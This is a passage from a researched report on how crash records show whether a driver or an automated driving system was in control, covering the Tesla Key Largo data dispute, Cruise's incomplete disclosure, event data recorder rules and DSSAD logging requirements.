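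The plaintiffs said that Tesla's system had indexed the snapshot properly and that someone at the company had later tried to delete it. They also accused Tesla of steering Riso away from the snapshot and of telling the court that Autopilot had not been engaged. A manager on Tesla's Autopilot team partly supported them, testifying that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's central database. Published accounts conflict on whether that copy survived. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the original file, untouched. It also dates Tesla's admission to May 2025, but the court had recorded the admission in April.

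The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect in Autopilot as proven. Courts usually reserve such penalties for willful or bad-faith conduct. Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for what they had spent recovering it.

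Her finding is the best available evidence of Tesla's intent, because she had the evidence from both sides. But even on Tesla's account, the company searched its own servers, wrongly reported that the data were not there, and stood by that answer until outsiders proved it wrong. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away, nobody could have corrected the error.

Both sides found useful evidence in the snapshot. According to the consultant's reconstruction, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, testified that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automated steering, yet Autopilot neither disengaged nor issued a warning. Tesla's lawyer called the data "an amazingly helpful piece of information" because, he said,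 they proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

The parties also gave different accounts of who was controlling the car. Electrek lists evidence that Autopilot was active and steering, and that the driver was neither braking nor steering. Tesla said in its statement on the verdict that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which "overrode Autopilot". As at Katy, both accounts can be true, because the driver was setting the speed while the system was steering.

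On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) breaks this down into $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla told Michigan Public (2025) and other outlets that the verdict was wrong.

Accounts differ on how much the missing data influenced the jury. An anonymous source familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact". Two outside experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasized weak driver monitoring and Tesla's failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The jury could have reached its verdict on those failings alone, but the recovered data were part of the evidence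 for them.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and called the argument over the data an "irrelevant issue". She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. They want the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. Their brief is mainly about damages and innovation, so the appeal may not produce a ruling on how companies must handle crash data.

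### Incomplete disclosure

A company can also preserve every record and still leave a regulator misinformed about an incident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Nobody was at the wheel, so the automated system was clearly in control, and Cruise had video of the whole sequence. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, they played or tried to play the video but did not mention the dragging, according to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

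The lawyers blamed poor leadership and a combative attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders or staff had set out to deceive the regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it admitted in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

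The public sees even less than the regulator. NHTSA publishes most of what manufacturers report about automation crashes, but it has allowed them to withhold some fields, including the written narrative, as confidential business information. Tesla routinely did so in reports published through 2025. Readers would expect to learn from the narrative whether the driver braked or the system disengaged, so without it an entry may confirm little more than that the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The unredacted fields can also lack detail. The NTSB could not tell from the database how Ford had learned of 11 of its 35 reported incidents.

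### Why manufacturers restrict access

Manufacturers have legitimate privacy reasons for controlling this data, since vehicle logs can reveal where someone went, whom they called and what they looked like while driving. Ford asks for a driver's consent to data sharing before BlueCruise can be used for the first time, and lets owners opt out later. It removes identifying details before analyzing data from its fleet, although it can still trace a dataset to a particular car for an investigation. Privacy is a good reason to keep these records from strangers, but a much weaker reason to refuse drivers who want their own data or courts that can keep the records sealed.

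Trade secrets are a stronger concern, because detailed logs can show a competitor what a system detects and how it chooses a path. The NTSB acknowledges that manufacturers have a "robust proprietary interest" in their fleet data, which they use to improve their systems. But investigators don't need most of that data to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The times of mode changes, the driver's inputs and the system's commands are usually enough, and a manufacturer could disclose those without revealing how its software recognizes objects.

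Manufacturers' data has also supported them in some cases. At Katy, the NTSB's preliminary account agrees with Tesla's early statement that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator. A manufacturer that expects its records to clear it has good reason to preserve them. But it is also free to publicize favorable records quickly and resist requests for the rest, so the cases it publicizes are a poor guide to what its other records contain.

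Outsiders are losing the ability to examine crash data themselves. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its controls on the data. If the Key Largo crash happened today, Greentheonly said, "I won't be able to extract the data."

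## Reading a vehicle's event data recorder

The event data recorder (EDR) is the only crash record in most American cars that outsiders can read without the manufacturer's help. The federal rule that standardizes its core contents, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require manufacturers to install one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have a compliant one. The rule has a weight limit, so it may exempt some heavy electric vehicles.

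An event data recorder (EDR) shows fairly well what a car did just before a crash, but much less reliably whether a person or an automated system made the car do it.

### How the recorder saves a crash

While the car is running, the recorder keeps the last few seconds of readings in a buffer, a block of temporary memory about the size of one record. New readings continually replace the oldest. The recorder copies the buffer to permanent memory only when a trigger occurs.

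The recorder is usually triggered when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. That takes an average deceleration of about 1.5 g. Hard braking on a dry road produces roughly 1 g, so a driver cannot trigger the recorder by braking alone. An airbag deployment also triggers it, however little the speed changes.

The recorder times every reading from "time zero", which is roughly when it detects the impact. In the international version of the rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), time zero is when the airbag software activates, the speed first changes abruptly, or a restraint deploys, whichever comes first. A label of "−2 seconds" therefore shows when a reading was taken relative to the impact, but not the time of day.

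Neither rule requires the record to include a date, so an investigator has to show that it belongs to the crash in question. The recorder stores a count of how many times the car had been switched on when the crash occurred, and the download also includes the current count. If the two counts are 4,112 and 4,114, someone has switched the car on twice since the crash. If they are hundreds apart, the record probably comes from an older collision.

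A crash can cut battery power before the recorder finishes copying its data, so capacitors in the airbag module supply backup power. A field in the record shows whether the copy is complete. A US recorder must lock the record of any crash that deployed an airbag and be able to hold two events from a single crash, while the UN regulation requires room for at least three.

### What the readings measure

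Part 563 lists 15 elements that every EDR must record. Most describe the impact and the restraints, such as how much the car's speed changed, when the front airbags fired and whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. Only three track the driving before the crash, though manufacturers can choose to record four more that do.

| Pre-crash element | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
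| Speed (required) | The speed indicated by one of the car's own subsystems | The true speed when the wheels are slipping |
| Accelerator pedal or engine throttle (required) | The position of one or the other, as a percentage | What pressed the pedal or opened the throttle |
| Service brake (required) | Whether a switch on the brake pedal is on or off | How hard the driver braked, and whether the automation braked |
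| Steering input (optional) | The angle of the steering wheel | Whether a person or a motor turned it |
| Engine speed (optional) | Revolutions per minute | Whose command set it |
| Antilock brakes and stability control (optional, two elements) | Whether each was working to keep the car from skidding | What started the skid |

The accelerator reading needs particular care because disputes such as the one over the Katy crash depend on it. The recorder stores a sensor's output, which can be the same whether a foot or a floor mat is holding the pedal down. NHTSA began collecting data from Toyota recorders in 2010, after claims of unintended acceleration and recalls for sticking and trapped pedals. Investigators in such cases have to examine the pedal as well as the data.

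The rule also accepts throttle position in place of pedal position, and the two can differ. In most modern cars a computer sits between the pedal and the engine, and cruise control can open the throttle when nobody is touching the pedal. An investigator who mistakes a throttle reading for a pedal reading could attribute the system's acceleration to the driver.

The brake reading is ambiguous too. SAE International noted in comments to NHTSA that "on" may mean only that the driver was resting a foot on the pedal or had tapped it to cancel cruise control.

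### From 5 seconds to 20

Part 563 originally required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second, or 11 readings for each data element, including the one at time zero. In December 2024, NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 201 readings.

A car at 70 mph travels 102.7 feet every second. At the old rate, it travels 51 feet between readings, and the record covers its last 513 feet. At the new rate, it travels 10 feet between readings, and the record covers its last 2,053 feet.

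NHTSA based the change on a study it commissioned from Virginia Tech. Five-second records missed the start of evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. Using recordings of everyday driving, the researchers estimated that a 20-second record would capture the driver's actions in 90% of cases, and that 12.3 seconds would be enough if intersections were excluded.

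SAE International objected that the study relied on old cars, some with recorders that ignored steering movements under 16 degrees. It also argued that the extra seconds would almost always show a car traveling steadily. General Motors considered 8 seconds more than enough.

Data on steady travel may add little to a reconstruction of the impact, but it matters a great deal in determining who or what was controlling the vehicle. A driver may have last touched a pedal 15 seconds before the crash, and a steady speed can be a clue, as it was in San Antonio. At Katy, the pedal took up to six seconds to reach 100%, so a 5-second record could easily have begun after the driver's foot, if it was his foot, was already down.

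The longer recordings were due in cars built from September 2027, but manufacturers petitioned for more time. In May 2026, NHTSA replaced the deadline with a schedule. Each manufacturer must ensure that 25% of the vehicles it builds with EDRs comply in the year from September 1, 2028, 50% in the next year and 75% in the year after that. All must comply from September 1, 2031, although small manufacturers get an extra year and companies that alter vehicles get two. Until then, two new cars may hold very different amounts of evidence.

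The industry argued that the longer record needs more memory, takes longer to save and may require larger capacitors and a redesigned circuit board. It also warned that some manufacturers might switch off their recorders, as they legally may, until they could redesign them. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that it "does not share that concern", but in 2026 it cited the same risk as a reason for the delay.

The hardware upgrade is cheap by either side's estimate. NHTSA put it at $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder, and the industry's main trade group put it at $5.40 per vehicle. The industry had a better argument about timing, since suppliers said they finish a new vehicle's software about 18 months before production starts. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed any delay and said most recorders would need only minor software changes and a little more memory.

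### Errors in the record

An EDR can miss an action that falls between two readings. If it takes two readings a second, for example, it can miss a quick tap of the brake. Drivers commonly switch off cruise control or partial automation this way, so the EDR can miss the moment when the driver switched the system off.

The readings in one row of a download may also come from different moments, because the recorder gathers data from several computers without synchronizing them. Suppose a driver brakes hard, and the next row combines a current speed reading with a brake pedal reading from 0.4 seconds earlier, before the driver touched the pedal. The row will show the car slowing with the pedal unpressed, as it would if the automation had braked.

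Timing relative to the impact is even less precise. Under Part 563, a reading labeled one second before time zero may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before time zero and time zero. A car at 70 mph travels 113 feet in 1.1 seconds. NHTSA kept this tolerance when it raised the sampling rate, so a newer recorder will take readings more often but may not time them any more accurately relative to the crash. Many recorders are probably more accurate than the rule requires, but an investigator can't assume so without evidence about the particular model.

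Rounding hardly matters for speed, which the UN regulation requires to the nearest 1 km/h, but it can hide small movements of the steering wheel. NHTSA gives the current US resolution for steering as 5 degrees, and the corrections that keep a car in its lane on a highway can be smaller than that. A flat line in the steering data therefore does not prove that nobody was steering.

Wheel slip affects the speed reading. *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles* (Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study according to which the indicated speed can differ from the car's actual speed by 10% during full braking with the antilock system working. Braked wheels turn too slowly to match the car's speed, so a car traveling at 60 mph might record 54. The error is likely to be much smaller if nobody braked, as in the two Ford crashes.

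Official crash tests do little to verify the readings most relevant to how the vehicle was being controlled. The UNECE regulation requires the data to survive a crash test, but it waives the accuracy requirements for data elements that do not operate normally during the test, such as engine and brake readings. A recorder can therefore pass even if the test never compared its brake reading with a real press of the pedal.

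Loss of power can erase all the data. Ford told NHTSA that the engine computer in one of its 2007 models could record more than 20 seconds of driving but had no backup power. The company later moved recording to the airbag module, which had backup power but recorded only 5 seconds.

### Crashes too soft to record

Many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists do not trigger an EDR, because a person weighs much less than a car. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along, the car loses about 4% of its speed. At 50 km/h that is a change of 2 km/h, a quarter of the 8 km/h threshold, and even at 130 km/h the change would be only about 5 km/h.

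Glancing blows cause the same problem. Böhm and colleagues describe a collision in a 30 km/h zone between a car and a motorcycle, neither of which had an EDR that outsiders could read. They doubt that an EDR would have triggered anyway. An estimate of the motorcycle's speed based on how far the rider was thrown could be off by up to 10 km/h either way. Video that the car had sent to its manufacturer, later obtained through a prosecutor's order, confirmed that the motorcyclist was speeding and showed that a passing car had blocked the driver's view.

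The UN regulation partly closes this gap. When a car deploys a device to protect people outside it, such as a hood that pops up to cushion a pedestrian, the recorder must make a recording and lock it. Part 563 has no equivalent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger US recorders, but NHTSA ruled this outside the scope of its 2024 amendment.

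### No required record of automation

The largest gap in Part 563 is that it does not require EDRs to record data on automation, although some manufacturers do so voluntarily. NHTSA found 2021 vehicles whose EDRs stored the status of adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and other features, and General Motors told the agency that its latest recorder captured 46 pre-crash elements. An investigator should check what a particular model stores before assuming the data does not exist.

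The longer recording, 20 seconds instead of 5, could make this voluntary data scarcer. The manufacturers' trade group warned that companies short of memory might stop recording the status of driver-assistance systems to make room for the extra seconds of required data, such as speed and braking. NHTSA accepted that some might do this, because Congress had told it to prioritize recording time.

The NTSB has been asking for automation data since its investigation of the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida. In 2017 it made three recommendations:

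- H-17-37 was the request that the Department of Transportation define "control status" data, including how often and for how long the driver and the system acted.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to make the data readily available to federal investigators and regulators.
- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with automation on. Without the miles, nobody can turn a count of crashes into a rate.

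The NTSB rated the response to all three unacceptable in 2020. In late 2024, the government's list of planned regulations included a first step toward adding partial automation to Part 563, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025, and the board's account gives no reason. In the 2024 amendment, NHTSA had said that automation data might help investigators, but that Congress had asked only how long recorders should run. The agency said it might return to the subject later.

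Honda, the supplier Bosch and the manufacturers' trade group all supported bringing US rules closer to the UN regulation, which covers the recording of automation. Bosch also suggested using separate recorders, such as the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), to show whether the driver or the system had control. The industry objected mainly to the length of the recording and the cost of redesigning hardware.

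In March 2026 the NTSB closed all three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". A replacement, H-26-3, asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 for all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. According to the NTSB letter to the agency, the recorder should store at least:

- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, and whether it refused an attempt to activate it
- any alerts it gave the driver
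- faults in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane-departure prevention, lane centering and partial automation

A record of refused activations would help when a driver believes a system is on but the car never allowed it to start. Putting the data in the EDR would also make it easier to access. San Antonio police could then have learned from their own download whether BlueCruise was engaged.

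But H-26-3 is narrower than H-17-37 in one respect, because its minimum list does not include which party was commanding each control or which initiated the last change. At Katy, a status field could have read "engaged" throughout the driver's override of the speed. Combined with the pedal reading, that field would have been enough to identify the override, but it would not have shown who turned the wheel.

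### What European recorders must store

The European Union has required EDRs in new models of passenger car since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. It published the UN regulation that sets out their contents as document 2021/1215.

| | US rule before the change | US rule after the phase-in | UN Regulation 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-crash recording | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | 20 seconds, 10 readings a second | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second |
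| Distance covered at 70 mph | 513 feet | 2,053 feet | 513 feet |
| Steering angle | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Cruise control and automated steering status | Not required | Not required | Required if the car has them |

The regulation's text supports the NTSB's view that it effectively captures Level 2 operation. UNECE lists a status for adaptive cruise control, which it labels Level 1 automation, and separate statuses for six categories of automatically commanded steering, ranging from low-speed parking to lane keeping and lane changes. If the record shows both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as "actively controlling", the car was by definition operating with at least Level 2 functions. The NTSB also describes the European recording as lasting 30 seconds, but the regulation requires only 5.

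The European format records speed control and steering separately, which makes it better for establishing what was controlling the vehicle than a single "automation on" field would be. For each function, it records whether the system was off, faulted, on but not controlling, or actively controlling. If the driver overrode the cruise control with the accelerator, the cruise control would presumably be recorded as "on but not controlling" while the steering remained active. The regulation does not spell this out, so an investigator would need to confirm how each manufacturer interprets the categories. The regulation also does not require the recorder to store who initiated a change, and with readings half a second apart, the data may not show whether the system shut off before or after the driver moved the wheel.

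For privacy, the regulation leaves out the vehicle's identification number, information about the driver, and the date, time and location of the crash. Investigators therefore need good custody records to tie a European download to a particular car. The regulation also leaves the tools for reading the data to national or regional law.

### Automation fitted after the sale

All of these rules assume that the manufacturer installed the automation, but Comma.ai sells a device that adds it to an existing car. The device costs about $999, plugs into the car's internal network and runs openpilot, software that provides lane centering and adaptive cruise control on more than 350 models, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. More than 30,000 vehicles use it, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving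 kit after a string of crashes*.

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on September 21, 2026, into five crashes in which cars with the Comma AI device hit slow or stopped vehicles. Three people died and as many as 11 were injured. The agency says the device was powered on or engaged in several of the crashes, according to *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026). In one crash, in Louisiana in February, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in a traffic lane with its warning lights on, killing two people in the Toyota's back seat.

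The Toyota's own EDR, if it complied with Part 563, would have stored the speed, the accelerator or throttle position, and the brake switch status. Those readings might suggest that cruise control was on, but they would not show whether the factory system or the added device was setting the speed. Even a recorder that stores automation status, which is optional, could mislead. It might show the factory lane centering as off while the device was steering, or show cruise control as active without showing that outside software was controlling it.

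The European rule would not fix this, because it requires automation status only from equipment that the car's manufacturer fitted. H-26-3 is also about new cars that can already drive at Level 2, so it would not necessarily cover a system that an owner adds later.

The best evidence is therefore likely to be on the device itself, which an owner can install and presumably remove without leaving any record in the EDR. Some owners run the software on a phone instead, according to 快科技. Investigators also need to establish which version was running, because openpilot's code is public and anyone can modify it. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that the Louisiana Toyota was using FrogPilot, a third-party version. If police read only the car's airbag module, they may never learn that a second system was on board.

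## Records designed to show whether the driver or the system was driving

Unlike an EDR, a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) keeps a running list of events whether or not the car crashes. From a complete list, an investigator can work out whether the driver or the system was driving at any moment in the past few months, and whether the system had prompted the driver to take over.

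*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping systems, contains the first UN rules for a device that records whether the driver or the system was driving. These Level 3 systems drive the car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 and limited the systems to 60 km/h. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, not including the United States.

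### What Regulation 157 requires the car to log

| Event | What the entry must distinguish, or what it means |
|---|---|
| Activation | The driver switched the system on |
| Deactivation | Whether the driver used the off switch, steered, accelerated while holding the wheel, or braked while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand | Whether the reason was a planned event such as a highway exit, an unplanned event such as roadwork, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or unfastened belt, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or turn signal |
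| Reduced or suppressed driver input | The system weakened or ignored the driver's command |
| Emergency maneuver (start and end) | The system acted to avoid or soften an imminent collision |
| Minimum-risk maneuver | The system began a maneuver to limit the danger, usually because the driver did not respond to a transition demand |
| Severe failure | Whether the fault was in the automated system or in the vehicle |
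| Collision | Separate entries for a detected collision and for a signal that triggers the EDR |
| Lane change | Start, end and abandonment, though the car can discard most routine changes if nothing else happens soon afterward |

If the driver presses the accelerator while holding the steering wheel, the system deactivates and the log records the deactivation. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand, which the log also records. At Katy, a log like this would have recorded whether the system deactivated after the driver pressed the accelerator, and roughly when.

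The regulation does not require the log to record when an override ends. If a driver presses the accelerator for two seconds without touching the wheel, the transition demand shows when the override began, but nothing in the log shows when the system regained control of the speed.

The entry for suppressed input covers cases in which the system weakens or ignores a driver's command that would create an imminent risk of collision. An EDR record of such a case could be misleading, because it might show a hard press of the accelerator that had little effect on the car.

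Each entry records the event, the reason for it, the date and the time. The time is given in whole seconds and must be accurate to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use when the event occurred, since an update can change how the system drives. The regulation does not require entries to include a location.

Regulation 157 does not set a minimum capacity for the memory. According to a footnote, the UN working party was considering 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. When the memory fills up, new entries replace the oldest, subject to any national rules on how long the data must remain available. The regulation does not require the car to lock the entries from a crash, so if someone repairs the car and keeps driving it, new entries could eventually replace them.

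The rule on alteration requires "adequate protection against manipulation", such as an anti-tampering design. The manufacturer chooses the method but must satisfy the testers who assess the car for approval. Under the more specific rules on physical survival, the data in a passenger car must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests, and investigators must be able to retrieve it after the main power supply fails.

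### A transition demand six seconds before a crash

Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h when it crashes, and the DSSAD contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Transition demand: unplanned event |
| 12:00:06 | Deactivation: override on steering control |
| 12:00:06 | EDR trigger |
| 12:00:06 | Detected collision |

An investigator can conclude that the system asked the driver to take over several seconds before the crash, but not that the driver noticed the request. The system was probably still driving for most of that time, because the log shows no deactivation before 12:00:06. A missing entry is good evidence only if the recorder was working, so the regulation lets a driver activate the system only when the DSSAD is operational.

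The driver's time to take over had also not run out. Unless there is a severe failure, the system must keep driving for at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it starts a minimum-risk maneuver. Even if each timestamp could be off by a full second, the crash came between four and eight seconds after the demand, so one-second resolution is enough to show that the ten seconds had not passed.

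The log also has no entry for an emergency maneuver. The regulation treats a collision as imminent when the car could not avoid it without braking at 5 m/s² or more, about half the acceleration due to gravity. The missing entry therefore suggests that the system did not detect the danger in time, or that the driver took over by steering before the system could respond.

The one-second resolution is much less helpful for timing the steering override. Entries with the same timestamp must indicate their order, so the investigator knows that the car logged the override before the collision, but not how long before. If both entries used the same clock, as they probably would, the gap is less than a second, during which the car could travel up to 36 meters. If the errors in the two timestamps were independent, the gap could be as much as two seconds, or 72 meters.

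If the driver overrode the system nearly a second before impact, the driver may have swerved to avoid something the system had missed, or swerved into something it would have passed safely. If the override came only a twentieth of a second before impact, the driver could hardly have changed the outcome, even though the log correctly shows that the system was off at impact. With a gap that short, it is even doubtful which came first, because the car needs time to register both a collision and an override, and the crash itself may have jerked the wheel.

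A European EDR records the steering angle every half-second, which can narrow down when a turn began. Suppose the readings show the wheel straight one second and half a second before impact, then turned 20 degrees at impact. The turn probably began within the last half-second. The steering angle alone cannot show who turned the wheel, but the DSSAD entry records the turn as the driver's. The DSSAD also records the transition demand, which came about a second before the EDR's five-second recording began.

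Investigators can align the DSSAD and EDR records without relying on either clock, because the DSSAD logs the signal that triggers the EDR. If the car has an EDR that meets the UN standard, Regulation 157 requires that investigators be able to download at least the last 30 seconds of DSSAD entries along with the EDR data, through the car's standard diagnostic port. If there were no entries in those 30 seconds, the download must at least include the last activation or deactivation since the car was switched on. Investigators can then tell whether the car was driving itself even if it had been cruising uneventfully for an hour.

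### Laws that depend on who was driving

Germany required a simpler log in 2017, before Regulation 157 existed. Section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, as enacted that year, applies to cars with a "highly or fully automated" driving function. The car must store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, whenever the system asks the driver to take over, and whenever the system has a technical fault. The Act requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident that caused injury or damage.

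Authorities that enforce traffic law can ask for the data, but only as much of it as they need to establish who was in control. The car's registered keeper must arrange for the data to go to anyone who needs it to pursue or defend a legal claim over an accident involving the car. Researchers can receive it in anonymous form. The Act left later regulations to settle where the data would be stored and who would be responsible for storing it. Those details caused much of the trouble in the Benavides case.

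The log is important in Germany because the Act allows drivers to turn their attention away from the road while the system drives. They must take over without delay when the system issues a takeover demand, or when it is obvious that they should. A dispute about a driver's conduct may therefore depend on the few seconds between the demand and the driver's response. The log matters less to an injured person, because the keeper is generally liable whoever was driving. A driver can avoid personal liability by showing they were not at fault, and the log may be their best evidence.

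The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties responsibility more directly to whether the system was engaged. While an authorized self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" rather than the driver, and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. That immunity ends if the person takes control, or if they fail to do so within the time allowed after a transition demand.

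In the example above, suppose the approved feature allowed ten seconds. A user-in-charge who did nothing would still have been immune when the car crashed at six seconds. One who grabbed the wheel half a second before impact would have been driving, and might have to justify their steering. A log that recorded time in whole seconds would be precise enough to settle the first case but not the second.

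A DSSAD record can show that the system was driving, but not that it drove badly. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) oversimplifies when it says that a record showing the system in control would establish that the company behind the system is legally liable. The company answers to the regulator for how its system drives, but an injured person would normally claim against the vehicle's insurer first, and the insurer might then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

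### What newer specifications add

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of automated driving, and its log does not show what the system detected. IEEE 1616.1, published in 2023, extends the idea of time-stamped flags to Level 3 to 5 systems generally. SAE International's standard J3197, first published in 2020, addresses the lack of detection data. It defines a common format and a minimum set of data for analyzing how an automated driving system performed around a trigger such as a crash, so it is more like an EDR for the automated system than a running list of who was driving. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

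China's GB 44497, which is mandatory, was issued in 2024 and took effect at the start of 2026. It combines time-stamped events with more detailed recordings around collisions. China is also writing a national rule on automated driving systems as a whole. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that this rule builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

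The UN's new regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The UN vehicle forum approved it in June 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations received formal notice on July 30, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. François Guichard, the working party's secretary, expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

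The forum approved a parallel global technical regulation for countries, such as the United States, that do not use the UN's approval system. The regulation does not automatically change US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, but can decline if it gives a written reason.

Both regulations have an annex on the DSSAD, based on guidance that the forum endorsed in 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of record:

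- The first is a list of time-stamped events like that in Regulation 157, with additions such as the car leaving the conditions its system was designed for.
- The second is a series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

The measurements should help investigators learn what a list of events cannot show. In the example above, they might show whether the system detected the obstacle before the driver touched the wheel. Camera images could be even more useful, because people can check them without relying on the system's interpretation of the scene. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafting group agreed in April 2026 to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. In the example, those images would begin just before the transition demand.

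Investigators may also find the newer logs easier to read. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes draft guidance that would require the data to be retrievable through a publicly available standard. In a car with manual controls, the display would also show when the system was activated and deactivated, although data protection rules could restrict access to the times. A police officer at the roadside might then see whether the car had been driving itself. The draft also allows storage outside the car. This would protect the data from a fire in the car, but if the manufacturer runs the server, investigators again depend on the company to find the data and hand it over.

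Cars approved under Regulation 157 may keep using the simpler log. Sweden asked the working party in January 2026 whether it planned to align the older rules with the newer ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Why Level 2 is missing

The drafters limited the DSSAD to systems that take over the whole driving task. At a meeting in September 2023, the International Telecommunication Union's representative said driver-assistance systems would need a DSSAD too, and China's representative raised the same issue. The carmakers' international association, OICA, replied that the DSSAD was not for driver assistance. The drafting group's US co-chair confirmed this but offered to advise on assistance systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD* (2023).

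The reason is probably legal. The UN regulation on Level 2 systems, reproduced on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, is based on the principle that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". If the driver is legally driving throughout, a device for showing when responsibility passed between driver and system seems to have nothing to record.

But the driver's legal role does not show whether the driver or the system was controlling the car. With a log of activations, overrides and deactivations, the NTSB could have established without special help from Ford that BlueCruise was on in the San Antonio crash. Such a log would also cover pedestrian collisions too gentle to trigger an EDR.

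A practical objection is that Level 2 drivers switch their systems on and off, and override them, much more often. If a car logged 100 such events a day, a memory of 2,500 entries would hold 25 days of driving instead of six months, which should still be enough if investigators secure the car soon after a crash. A more serious concern is that drivers might treat the log as proof that the car was responsible. Lawmakers can address this by stating that an entry showing the system engaged does not change the driver's duties.

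One alternative is to record more about Level 2 in the EDR. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a proposal to add a data element for the status of driver-assistance systems to the UN's EDR regulation. This would probably be easier than adding a second recorder, and the NTSB wants something similar in the United States. But even a 20-second EDR recording could miss an earlier deactivation that the driver did not notice, which is the kind of event a running log preserves well.

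### Privacy and cost

A log that runs whether or not the car crashes collects data mostly about people who have done nothing wrong. The German version is especially revealing because it stores a location with each change of control, which could show a driver's regular route to work. When Germany was considering the law, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, objected that the bill lacked clear rules on data protection and data security. It wanted cars to meet legal minimum standards before approval, according to a document published by the Bundestag, the lower house. It also criticized the bill for shifting too much of the remaining risk onto drivers.

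Regulation 157 reduces the privacy risk by leaving out location. It also allows national law to replace the date and time in entries downloaded with EDR data with the number of seconds before the trigger. An investigator needs that interval much more than the date, if other evidence ties the record to the right crash. These safeguards don't help drivers who worry about what the log says, which may be that the system found them unbuckled or unavailable just before a crash. A court can reasonably want that information, so the best protection is probably to limit who can obtain it and when.

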